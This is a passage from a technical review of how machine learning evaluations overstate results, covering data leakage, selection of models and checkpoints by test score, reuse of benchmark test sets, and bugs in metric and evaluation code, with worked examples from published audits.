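| Duplicates | +0.013 to +0.026 in high-capacity models, at 10% duplication | +0.0152, with 20% of test rows copied into training |
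| Best of ten configurations by test score | +0.040 | not tested |

Runs on the same dataset are not independent, so Sharma averaged them and based the statistics on eight values per leak, one for each dataset. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.62 to 4.89 percentage points for target encoding, 0.63 to 3.39 for feature selection and 0.40 to 2.80 for duplicates. They exclude zero but don't establish which of the three leaks is worst. The target encoding average depends heavily on one dataset, a survey on extramarital affairs, which had a value of 9.79 points. Without it, the average would fall from 2.42 to 1.36 points, below the average for feature selection.

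The target encoding experiment also confirms that the leak inflates scores more when categories are small. Sharma assigned rows to categories at random, so any gain had to come from the leak. For logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 2.87 with five and 0.61 with 50.

### Features per sample

Roth found that the average inflation from feature selection was only 0.001 on 72 typical datasets, far below Sharma's 0.0193. But on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, Roth's average was 0.018, close to Sharma's, and inflation reached 0.10 on some datasets with about as many features as rows.

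Most of Sharma's datasets belong with the second group. They originally had between four and 150 features, but Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each before selecting the best 25. Seven of the eight then had more than one feature for every ten rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features, with added noise | Features per row | Inflation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 154 | 1.03 | 4.94 |
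| Wine | 178 | 163 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Synthetic, small | 250 | 170 | 0.68 | 5.11 |
| Synthetic, many features | 800 | 450 | 0.56 | 3.22 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 180 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,797 | 320 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Election survey | 944 | 160 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Affairs survey | 6,366 | 158 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Inflation averages 3.5 points on the four datasets with the highest ratios of features to rows and 0.4 points on the other four. This fits the reasoning about chance correlations. Among p noise features measured on n rows, the strongest chance correlation is roughly √(2 ln p / n), which is about 0.6 for the textbook example and about 0.06 for Roth's median dataset. The number of rows matters more than the number of features, which enters the formula only through its logarithm, so the ratio is only a convenient summary.

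The leak's effect also depends on the strength of the real features. The iris data have only four real features, so at least 21 of the 25 selected columns must be noise. The breast cancer data have 30, which could fill all 25 places, and the leak added nothing there. The leak does the most harm in a study with a few dozen patients, thousands of genes and a weak true signal, and neither preprint's average is a good guide to its effect in such a study.

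### Label-free steps

Moscovich and Rosset argued in 2022 that even steps which ignore the labels can be unsafe to run on the full dataset. According to Sharma's account of their work, rescaling, grouping rare categories and dropping features with low variance can all bias cross-validation. The bias can go in either direction, and its size depends on the data and the rest of the pipeline.

The results are compatible because Moscovich and Rosset show what can happen, while the two preprints measure the average effect. Positive and negative effects can average out to nearly zero. In Sharma's synthetic dataset with many features, for example, median imputation on all rows lowered the AUROC by 0.65 points. Sharma removed 20% of the values completely at random. This is a mild test because real values often go missing for reasons connected with the outcome.

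It makes sense to fit every preprocessing step on the training rows only, since standard software does this with almost no extra work. Scaling on the full dataset is leakage, but it is a poor reason to reject a published score if there are thousands of rows and few features, because a correct evaluation would probably give almost the same number. Imputation needs a closer look, because a method that uses the labels can distort the score far more than filling in the median.

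### Civil war prediction

The civil war study from the first section shows such damage in published work. Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on predicting civil war and found 12 with results on held-out data and complete shared code and data. Four of the 12 had leakage. These were the only four with claims that machine learning models such as random forests were better than logistic regression, and all four had appeared in leading journals of political science or international relations.

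The largest leak was in a paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. Over 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. They imputed the training and test sets together, with a method that also used the outcome. Suppose that in the training data, countries at war tend to be poor. If a test row labelled "war" has no figure for national income, the imputation method fills in a low one. The random forest then predicts war from an income value that was derived partly from the label.

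This explains why imputation could be harmless in Sharma's experiment but seriously harmful here. Sharma filled one value in five with a median that ignored the labels, whereas Muchlinski and colleagues filled nearly the whole test set with values based on the labels. Their approach comes from research that tries to explain past wars. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that researchers doing such work routinely impute the whole dataset at once, which does no harm unless they then use part of it to test predictions.

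Two other papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, have the same leak. These researchers split the imputed data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released into training and test sets, but the imputation had already used every row's outcome, so no later split could remove the leak. Wang's paper was a critique of errors in an earlier version of Muchlinski and colleagues' work. Another published critique also missed the imputation problem, which remained in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues revised in response.

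The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a different fault. Its inputs included other datasets' records of civil wars, which gave the model the answer almost directly. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed these variables, none of the models did better than a rule that repeats the previous year's outcome.

After correction, machine learning still beat logistic regression in only one of the four papers, Wang's, where its lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. (The remaining lead belongs to another of Wang's models, since the random forest described in the first section fell behind logistic regression.) Leakage had raised the scores of logistic regression too, but the more flexible models gained more from it. This helps explain why the four papers with leakage were the same four that claimed an advantage for machine learning. If leakage had affected four of the 12 papers at random, the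 chance of such a match would have been one in 495.

Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by reading the code, because none of them could be detected from the text of the papers. With one exception, they did not run the code of papers in which they had noticed no error, so the true count may be higher than four.

### The cancer microbiome paper

Preprocessing can also add information about the answer to data that contained none. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that machine learning could tell types of cancer apart by traces of microbial DNA and RNA in tumour and blood samples. The samples came from many hospitals and laboratories, so the researchers normalised the data to remove technical differences between sources.

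Gihawi and colleagues re-examined the work in 2023 and found two major errors. Many of the supposedly microbial sequences were human, and the normalisation had created artificial patterns that distinguished the cancer types. These patterns appeared even for microbes whose raw counts were zero in nearly all samples.

Adjusting data for differences between laboratories can make zeros informative. As a simplified example, suppose a microbe is absent from every sample, and the adjustment turns the zeros from one laboratory into 0.3 and those from another into −0.1. If the first laboratory handled mostly kidney tumours and the second mostly lung tumours, the adjusted values now largely separate the two cancers.

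Splitting the data first would not help in this example, because the adjustment learned from the training rows would give the test rows from each laboratory the same two values, and the classifier would still score well. The leak is closer to an illegitimate feature than to a poor separation of training and test data. A researcher could detect it by training the same classifier on the raw counts, or by checking whether the features the classifier relies on most were present in the samples at all.

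*Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. Tumours may still differ in the microbes they contain, but a classifier that can identify a cancer from a column of adjusted zeros provides no evidence that they do.

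## Choosing models, checkpoints and seeds by their test scores

A researcher who tests several models and reports the best result can publish a score that is too high, even after splitting the data properly and fitting every preprocessing step on the training rows alone. Every test score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several scores tends to belong to a model that was lucky. The same thing happens when a researcher uses test scores to choose a random seed or decide when to stop training.

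### The best of k candidates

Suppose a researcher tests k models on the same n test items, and all of them have the same true accuracy p. As in the first section, the error of each score has a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Call the k errors e₁ to e_k. Each averages zero, but the largest of them does not. To find a limit on it, take any positive number λ. The exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of the exponentials of all the errors, which gives

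exp(λ E[max e_i]) ≤ E[exp(λ max e_i)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ e_i)] ≈ k exp(λ²σ²/2).

The last step treats the errors as normally distributed, which is a good approximation with hundreds of test items. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives a limit of (ln k)/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln k)/σ, so

E[max e_i] ≤ σ√(2 ln k).

With p = 0.8, n = 1,000 and k = 20, σ is about 1.3 percentage points and the limit is 3.1 points. The limit is somewhat loose for small k. The largest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87σ, so the expected excess is about 2.4 points. The researcher would typically report about 82.4% for models that are all 80% accurate.

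| Candidates tested | Expected excess, 1,000 test items | Expected excess, 10,000 test items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Testing 1,000 models instead of 20 less than doubles it. Test set size matters more, because using ten times as many items cuts the inflation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

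These figures assume independent errors, but real candidates often fail on the same items. If the test set contains many hard items, all the scores fall together and no candidate gains an advantage. The inflation comes only from differences in which items the candidates get wrong, so twenty copies of one model would produce none. If exactly one of any two models is right on a share q of the test items, the inflation is multiplied by √(q / 2p(1 − p)). Independent models with 80% accuracy (p = 0.8) would differ on 32% of the items. If they differ on only 8%, the factor is one half, and the best of 20 exceeds the truth by 1.2 points instead of 2.4.

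Candidates usually also differ in true accuracy, so choosing by test score tends to find a better model, but the winner's test score is still too high on average. Choosing by validation score avoids this bias, because a model that was lucky on the validation items is no more likely to be lucky on the test items.

Heavy use of the validation set can still lead to a poor choice, because the configuration that scores best there may only have been lucky. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined this in searches over hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. About 60% of the searches didn't show this effect, and repeated cross-validation reduced it substantially compared with a single validation set. The effect doesn't inflate the final score if the test set has stayed out of the search.

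### Seeds and checkpoints

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters, so each seed produces a slightly different model. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "golden seed" for training with many seeds and keeping the best model. That model may just suit the particular test items, or it may be better than what the method usually produces. Anyone who retrains with a new seed should expect only the method's average performance, even if the winning model has a real advantage that it keeps in use. The average score over seeds is therefore the right one for a claim about the method.

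A single training run also produces many candidates, because researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, often after every epoch (one pass through the training data). The test score goes up and down between epochs, so reporting its highest value also means taking the best of k, with k sometimes in the hundreds. Neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes, so the score is inflated less than it would be with k independent models.

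Roth's average AUROC gains of about 0.04 from choosing configurations and seeds by test score were measured on tabular datasets with a median of 1,901 rows. Many specialised benchmarks have far smaller test sets.

### An audit of graph anomaly detection

One such field is graph-level anomaly detection, which aims to pick out unusual graphs. A graph is a network of nodes and links, such as a molecule with its atoms and bonds. Developers often train detectors on normal graphs alone because labelled anomalies are scarce and new ones may look different. A user with only normal graphs can't compute an AUROC, which requires examples of both kinds, so choosing a checkpoint by its AUROC relies on labels that the user would not have.

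Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, audited UB-GOLD, a benchmark that provides shared code for 12 detectors. Its developers had disclosed that they tuned hyperparameters on the test set, and they described their results as upper bounds. They had not disclosed that the code also keeps the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC. The code's history suggests how this came about. On 6 May 2024 the developers added a validation set of only normal graphs, for which AUROC is undefined. Later that day they added a rule that selects the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC. The next day they replaced the validation set with the test set.

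Lu and Yan evaluated these 12 detectors and nine more recent ones on nine datasets. They completed each training run and then compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint from it:

- take the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC;
- take the final checkpoint;
- take the checkpoint that gives the lowest average anomaly score to normal graphs held out from training.

The training run and hyperparameters were the same, so any difference in score came from the rule for choosing a checkpoint. For the 12 UB-GOLD detectors, choosing by test AUROC added 5.12 points over the final checkpoint (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24), on a scale from 0 to 100. It added 4.13 points over the rule based on normal graphs, and each detector gained at least two points on average over both alternatives. Eight of the recent detectors save checkpoints, and these gained 6.69 points over the final one. In a separate experiment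 where the anomalies and normal graphs came from different datasets, the 12 detectors gained 9.84 points.

Small test sets help explain such large gains. One of the nine datasets, BZR, has 405 molecules, of which 319 count as anomalies. Each of its five test folds therefore has about 81 molecules, only about 17 of them normal. The AUROC of a detector with no skill, tested on *a* anomalies and *b* normal molecules, has a standard error of √((*a* + *b* + 1)/(12*ab*)), which is about eight points here.

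Lu and Yan estimated how much of the gain was luck by randomly splitting the test graphs of eight datasets in half 200 times. A checkpoint chosen on one half beat the final checkpoint by 2.86 points on the other half, so the labels did help find better checkpoints. Choosing on the same half used for the reported score added another 3.64 points. About half of the total gain of 6.50 points therefore came from selecting and reporting on the same graphs. The total is larger than the 5.12 points in the main result partly because scores on half a test set are noisier, so the split between luck and real improvement applies only roughly to that result.

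Two other checks gave similar results. Lu and Yan shuffled the test labels so that no checkpoint could be truly better than another, and the best checkpoint still beat the final one by 3.80 points, compared with 5.32 for the true labels. This somewhat overstates the role of noise, because the best checkpoint on shuffled labels was chosen from the whole training run, whereas the benchmark's rule can stop early. They also found the best epoch in a run with one seed and used the checkpoint from that epoch in a run with another seed, which reduced the gain from 5.32 points to 2.55.

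Individual detectors differed widely from the averages. InfoGraph-IF gained 8.44 points from a checkpoint chosen on separate labelled graphs, which suggests that it usually works better before the end of training. SIGNET, one of the two best detectors, showed no clear gain.

If the paper claims that its method works without labelled anomalies, even the part of the gain that comes from better checkpoints is inflation, because the method's users could not have chosen those checkpoints this way. A better selection rule that needs no anomalies might recover some of that gain, but Lu and Yan tried several other rules and none closed the gap.

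They also found that reporting the best of three seeds instead of their average raised the final checkpoint's score by 2.57 points. Chance variation alone would produce a similar gain of about 2.3 points, because the largest of three normal draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.7 points.

Inflation of this size does not necessarily change which detector ranks first. With tuned hyperparameters, SIGNET and CVTGAD were the top two of the 21 detectors under all three rules, although they swapped places under the rule based on normal graphs.

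| Method | Best test checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Chosen on normal graphs | Chosen on normal graphs, default hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| InfoGraph-IF | 69.5 | 59.8 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
| Simple graph statistics | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

The method in the last row compares simple properties of graphs, such as their size and counts of small patterns. It has no checkpoints, so checkpoint selection can't raise its score. InfoGraph-IF beats it by more than seven points with the checkpoint that scores best on the test set, but falls two points behind it with the final checkpoint. Selection therefore matters most when only one of the compared methods can benefit from it. CVTGAD ranks fourth with default hyperparameters, so its position near the top depends partly on tuning with the test set.

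Lu and Yan also read the code of 14 other projects in the field. Eight used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters, and five did not. For the remaining project, Lu and Yan could not tell which of two results the paper reported. In one project, GLADPro, choosing checkpoints by test labels would mean reporting the score of an almost untrained model on AIDS, a dataset of molecules. The rule chose the first epoch, which had an AUROC of 55, while the fully trained model scored 34.

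The count applies only to the released versions of the code. Lu and Yan do not claim that these versions produced the published numbers, and they could not reproduce the published results of every recent method. The evidence for the gain is stronger, because they compared the rules within the same runs and fixed their main criteria before seeing results for eight of the 12 detectors.

### When the rule changes the winner

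In a neighbouring field, the choice of checkpoint did change which method came first. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, studied detectors that look for unusual nodes, such as fraudulent accounts, in one large graph. The detectors learn from a few labelled anomalies of one kind and must also find kinds they have never seen. Hossain and colleagues ran two published methods, DEMO and NSReg, and their own method, OUTPOST, with ten seeds each on seven graphs. They scored every run twice, at the epoch with the best test score and at the epoch with the best validation score.

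When each method was scored at the epoch with its best test result, OUTPOST and NSReg each led on three graphs and DEMO on one. Under the validation rule, NSReg led on five and OUTPOST on two. On the Photo graph, DEMO fell from first place, with an AUROC of 0.888, to last, with 0.774. The order on Photo under the validation rule is uncertain, because the three methods were within 0.02 of each other and scores varied by about 0.05 to 0.06 between seeds.

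For OUTPOST, choosing the epoch on the test set added 0.045 to 0.080 to the score on three small graphs where researchers had relabelled rare categories as anomalies. On three graphs with real fraud labels, it added only 0.002 to 0.014. Hossain and colleagues connect the difference to how the benchmarks were made, but the experiment doesn't separate this from a second explanation. The fraud graphs contain no unseen kinds of anomaly, so their validation anomalies resemble the test anomalies, and a validation score is more likely to identify a good epoch.

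### Reuse of one test set by a whole field

A field can select by test score even if no single paper does. When hundreds of papers use the same public test set, researchers notice the methods that do well on it and build on them. Leech and colleagues call this "meta-contamination". The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that such reuse removes the usual statistical guarantees. The scores may still be about right, however.

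The formula for the best of k suggests that reusing a large test set many times inflates the best score only slightly. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 50,000 images that researchers commonly use for testing. At 80% accuracy, σ is only 0.18 points, so even the best score among a million equally good models would exceed their true accuracy by less than one point.

But the formula assumes that the candidates were fixed before anybody saw a test score. Using each score to design the next candidate can inflate the result much more. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and somebody submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will get about 55%. The submitter can do much better by reversing every sheet that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all the sheets on each question. After the reversals, the sheets score about 1.3 points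 above chance on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k sheets and n questions, its accuracy is about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 79% here, although the submitter knows nothing about the questions and would get 50% on new ones.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether years of reusing the same test images had done similar damage to image recognition. They built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and paid online workers to confirm the labels. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. The model that scored best on the original images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

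Some later papers treat this drop as evidence of overfitting through reuse. Roth, for instance, writes that it shows how repeated use of the test set had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They divide the drop into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, which arises because researchers have fitted their models to the old test set;
- a distribution gap, which arises because the new images differ systematically from the old ones;
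- a sampling error, which is at most about one point for 10,000 images.

Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that adaptivity was not the main cause. Adaptivity would be expected to hurt newer models more, since their designers had more years of test scores to learn from. Across the models, accuracy on the new images was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old images, minus 20.2 points, so a model with 60% on the old images would lose 13.6 points and one with 80% would lose 11.4. The ranking also stayed nearly the same. The same pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, where the slope was 1.69 instead of 1.11.

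Recht and colleagues also showed that accuracy is sensitive to the choice of images. Their main test set matched the original images on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image belonged to its category. When they instead took the images with the highest selection frequencies from the same pool, average accuracy was two points higher than on the original test set. Accuracy could thus differ by 14 points between two sets of correctly labelled images from the same source. A distribution gap could therefore plausibly explain the whole drop, but some overfitting is still possible. Recht and colleagues point out that reusing the test set might have inflated every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which would leave the models' ranking and the slope unchanged.

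Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a reason why the new images were harder (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who approve it, from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. Candidate photographs from Flickr generally had lower frequencies than ImageNet's, because the makers of ImageNet had already removed unclear images. A Flickr photograph approved by seven or eight workers out of ten was therefore more likely to be an unclear image approved by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same result.

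Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those with ten heads, the kept coins look just like the rigged ones but are still fair. Reporting the best of k is the same error, because the researcher selects on a noisy measurement and then trusts it.

They measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the earlier measurements had put the new ones two points ahead. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting could explain some of that remainder, but so could other differences between the two sets of images. The drop of 11 to 14 points therefore doesn't measure how much reuse inflated the scores.

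Data competitions allow a more direct test. The company Kaggle shows participants a public ranking during a competition but uses separate test data for the final ranking. If both sets are random parts of the same data, they have the same distribution. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public ranking was a very good guide to the final one. Unlike authors who report their scores on a public benchmark, however, competitors know that separate data will decide the result, which gives them a reason not to overfit to the public score.

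The small effect of reuse has several possible explanations. Recht and colleagues suggest that the models researchers build may be too similar for selection to do much harm, and they observed that neural networks made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10. Work by Feldman and colleagues indicates that tasks with many categories are harder to overfit. For example, the trick with random answer sheets works much less well when each question has 1,000 possible answers.

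Arora and Zhang proposed another way to bound the possible damage. They ask how much information it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If b bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^b that the expert could have listed in advance, so the formula for the best of k limits the damage to σ√(2b ln 2), however the researcher found the model. For a 100-bit description and ImageNet's 50,000 images, the limit is about two points.

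None of this excuses the practices in the graph anomaly papers. A BZR fold has about 81 molecules, compared with ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Lu and Yan similarly distinguish repeated use of large public test sets from selecting checkpoints within each training run.

### Limiting what test scores reveal

Somebody who controls a test set can also limit how much each answer reveals about it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues describe a reusable holdout. The analyst has full access to the training set but can only send questions about the holdout set, such as a model's accuracy on it, to a program called Thresholdout. For each question, the program takes these steps:

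1. It computes the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, for example 0.04, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget has run out, it stops answering.

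Suppose a model scores 0.85 on the training set and 0.84 on the holdout set. The program returns 0.85, and the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 0.70 instead, the program adds noise and might return 0.71. The analyst then learns that the model is overfitting, but this answer uses up part of the budget. The analyst can therefore ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. The noise keeps any single holdout record from having much influence on the answers, an idea from privacy research.

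Dwork and colleagues tested this with an analyst who uses the holdout set to check which variables correlate with the answer, builds a classifier from those variables, and scores it on the same holdout set. With an ordinary holdout set, the score is too high for the same reason as with the noise features in the previous section. Checking the correlations by cross-validation would not help. Thresholdout avoided the overfitting. Before Thresholdout, the only known safe method was to collect a new holdout set whenever a decision had depended on the old one.

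Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* (2015) for competitions, where the organiser mainly needs an accurate score for the best submission so far. The organiser picks a step size, such as one percentage point, and does the following with each new submission:

1. Compute its accuracy on the hidden test set.
2. If this beats the best published score by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
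3. Otherwise, leave the published score as it was and reveal nothing else.

If the best published score is 80%, a submission that scores 80.4% leaves it unchanged, while one that scores 82.3% raises it to 82%. This defeats the trick with random answer sheets. After the first few sheets, hardly any new one beats the best by a full step, so the submitter can't tell which sheets scored above 50% and which to reverse. More generally, the published score can rise only a limited number of times, and most submissions get the same reply, so participants can't use the replies to fit the peculiarities of the test set very closely.

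The Ladder may also help explain the ImageNet result. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers are in effect already following the algorithm if they use a test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best. Recht and colleagues mention this as a possible reason they saw so little overfitting, although their data gave no clear reason to prefer it to another explanation, the similarity of the models.

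Both methods work only if the people who build the models can't see the test labels. A competition server can keep the labels hidden, but a researcher who downloads a benchmark with its labels can compute the exact test score after every epoch, as UB-GOLD's code does.

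## Metric and evaluation code that computes the wrong quantity

Even without data leakage, errors in the evaluation code can make a score wrong. The code may load the wrong labels, match outputs with the wrong answers, break ties in the model's favour, average the results incorrectly, or measure an older method unfairly.

### Loading and labelling

In 2023 Jiang and colleagues published a text classifier based on gzip, an ordinary file compression program. Two texts that share many phrases take up less space when gzip compresses them together, so the compressed lengths show how similar the texts are. The classifier labels a new text by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the training texts most similar to it. The paper quickly drew attention because such a simple method seemed to beat BERT, a neural language model, on several datasets.

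On one of them, DengueFilipino, gzip scored 99.8% and BERT 97.9%. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, points out that the training and test data for this dataset appear to be identical, presumably because of a loading error. Each test text therefore had a copy of itself as its nearest neighbour. The classifier used two neighbours, and Opitz reports that choosing between them at random gave 85.1%. Since the copy is almost always right, the other neighbour must have been right about 70% of the time, which is a rough estimate of the accuracy without the copies.

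UB-GOLD, the graph anomaly benchmark from the previous section, has a labelling error in two toxicity tasks, Tox21 HSE and PPAR-gamma. Detectors are supposed to train on inactive molecules and then flag active ones as anomalies. Lu and Yan found that the loader assigns 0 to the first label it meets in the training file and 1 to the other, then trains on the molecules marked 1. Both files start with an inactive molecule, so the detectors trained on active molecules and then had to flag active molecules as anomalies.

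Lu and Yan excluded both tasks from their experiments. The error probably lowers scores, because a detector that has learned the features of active molecules should rate them as less anomalous than inactive ones. Lu and Yan also had to reverse the output of one detector, GraphDE, because it gives the probability that a graph is normal, and an anomaly score should be high for abnormal graphs. Without the reversal, an AUROC of 0.70 would become 0.30.

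### Matching outputs to answers

Evaluation code also must compare each output with the correct answer for the same test case. Lu and Yan corrected this pairing for UB-GOLD's two-stage detectors, which first summarize each graph as a list of numbers and then look for outliers. If a program pairs scores with labels at random, the expected AUROC is 0.5, however good the detector is.

Language models make matching harder because they answer in free text. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites two scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 63.7% with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness. The paper attributes the gap to differences in the prompts and in how each program extracts the answer. If a model replies "The correct option is C", a program that expects the letter at the start of the reply marks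 it wrong, while one that searches the whole reply marks it right.

"Accuracy on MMLU" doesn't specify a prompt or a rule for extracting answers, so neither score is simply the correct one. The error arises when a paper measures its own model with one program and takes a rival's score from the other. The paper could then report a gain of 14.9 points even if the two models were identical.

Masters and colleagues also regraded stored outputs under different rules. On τ-bench, a test of how well agents use software tools, the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed when the grader changed. On MLE-Bench, which sets agents machine learning tasks, the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under another definition of a pass.

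When a second language model grades the answers, the evaluation program must read that model's verdicts. OpenAI Evals, an evaluation library, converts some unreadable verdicts into fixed scores, so the final average includes scores that the grading model did not assign.

### Breaking ties

The gzip paper's best-known problem was how its code scored ties. The classifier used two neighbours, so a tie occurred whenever their labels differed. The code counted a prediction as correct if either label was right, even though a classifier in real use has to choose one label without knowing the answer. The programmer Ken Schutte described this scoring as "top-2" accuracy.

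Jiang and colleagues disclosed the rule in an appendix and also applied it to other nearest-neighbour methods. But BERT gives a single answer, so the rule could not help it. *gzip knn* (2023), an independent reimplementation, identifies this unequal treatment as the biggest issue.

Opitz recalculated the scores with random tie-breaking. Let O be the accuracy if every tie that includes the right label counts as correct, and P the accuracy if every such tie counts as wrong. With two neighbours, a random choice picks the right label in half of these ties on average, so the expected accuracy is (O + P)/2.

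| Dataset | BERT | gzip, original rule | gzip, random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 83.8% | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Kirundi news | 87.9% | 90.5% | 80.7% |
| Swahili news | 89.7% | 92.7% | 84.2% |
| Average of seven datasets | 88.1% | 82.0% | 73.0% |

Accuracy was inflated by nine points on average, which means that about 18% of the test texts had one neighbour with the right label and one with a wrong label. With the corrected scores, gzip lost to BERT on all three African-language datasets where it had previously won. With only five training examples per category, however, gzip still beat BERT by 26.6% to 24.0% on Kinyarwanda and 41.6% to 39.6% on Swahili.

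Ties caused even larger errors in knowledge graph completion. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France). To test a model, researchers hide the last part of a triple and have the model score every entity in the graph as a possible answer. They rank the entities by score and average 1/rank of the correct entity over all test triples. This average is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 for a perfect model.

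*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth et al., 2019) found that some evaluation code ranked the correct entity ahead of any others with the same score. A model that gives every entity the same score would then get a perfect mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 1. With random tie-breaking among 14,500 entities, its expected MRR would be about 0.0007.

Two real neural networks, ConvKB and CapsE, came close to this extreme. On average, they gave the correct entity the same score as 125 and 197 other entities, respectively, compared with 0.002 for an older network, ConvE. The cause was ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero. It set 87% of the values in ConvKB and 92% in CapsE to zero, so the rest of the network received the same values for many different entities.

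| Method | Published MRR on FB15k-237 | MRR with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 |
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 |

The three methods with the highest published scores now had the three lowest. KBAT's original code also leaked test triples into training, which is another cause of its drop. After Sun and colleagues fixed the leak, KBAT scored 0.157 no matter where they placed the correct entity among tied candidates.

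### Averaging over the test set

An average depends on which cases the evaluation code counts. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 45, and crashes on 10. Its success rate is 45% if crashes count as failures, but 50% if the code drops them. If the agent crashes mostly on long tasks, dropping those runs also makes the test easier. Counting every crash as a failure can also be unfair, since some crashes come from the testing equipment rather than the agent.

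Reporting failed runs beside the headline score would let readers check how the score accounts for them. Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating language models and agents, and none does this. Of the 51 entries in the audit (one repository counts twice because it handles failures in two ways), 31 drop failures without a visible count, 11 absorb them into the score, and nine record them somewhere else.

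Programs usually process test cases in batches, and some forecasting code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026), an audit of forecasting code, traces this setting to the code of a model called Informer, from which later projects inherited it. With 1,000 test cases and batches of 128, the program scores 896 cases and discards 104. With batches of 32 it discards only eight, and with batches of 512 it discards 488. The reported error therefore depends on the batch size, which should have no effect on it, and anyone who adjusts the batch size to improve the test score may be choosing which cases to leave out.

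*XCTFormer* (2026) explains why programmers discarded the last batch. Suppose two batches of 100 cases each have an average error of 0.40, and a last batch of ten has 0.70. The plain average of the three batches is 0.50, because it gives the ten cases as much weight as each batch of 100. Discarding the last batch gives 0.40, which is closer to the correct average of 0.414, where each batch is weighted by its size.

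The audit found that the problem mostly affects small datasets and that several papers now publish results with and without the last batch. S-Mamba still has the setting to drop incomplete batches switched on, but it tests one case at a time, so no cases are dropped. Finding the setting in the code is therefore not enough to show that a score is wrong.

Occasionally the published numbers are enough to prove an error. *When Error Metrics Contradict* (2026), a technical note that has not been through peer review, identifies a paper in *Artificial Intelligence Review* whose root mean squared errors (RMSE) are smaller than its mean absolute errors (MAE). This is impossible if both describe the same predictions. The variance of the absolute errors |e| can't be negative, so

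mean(e²) − (mean |e|)² ≥ 0, and therefore RMSE ≥ MAE.

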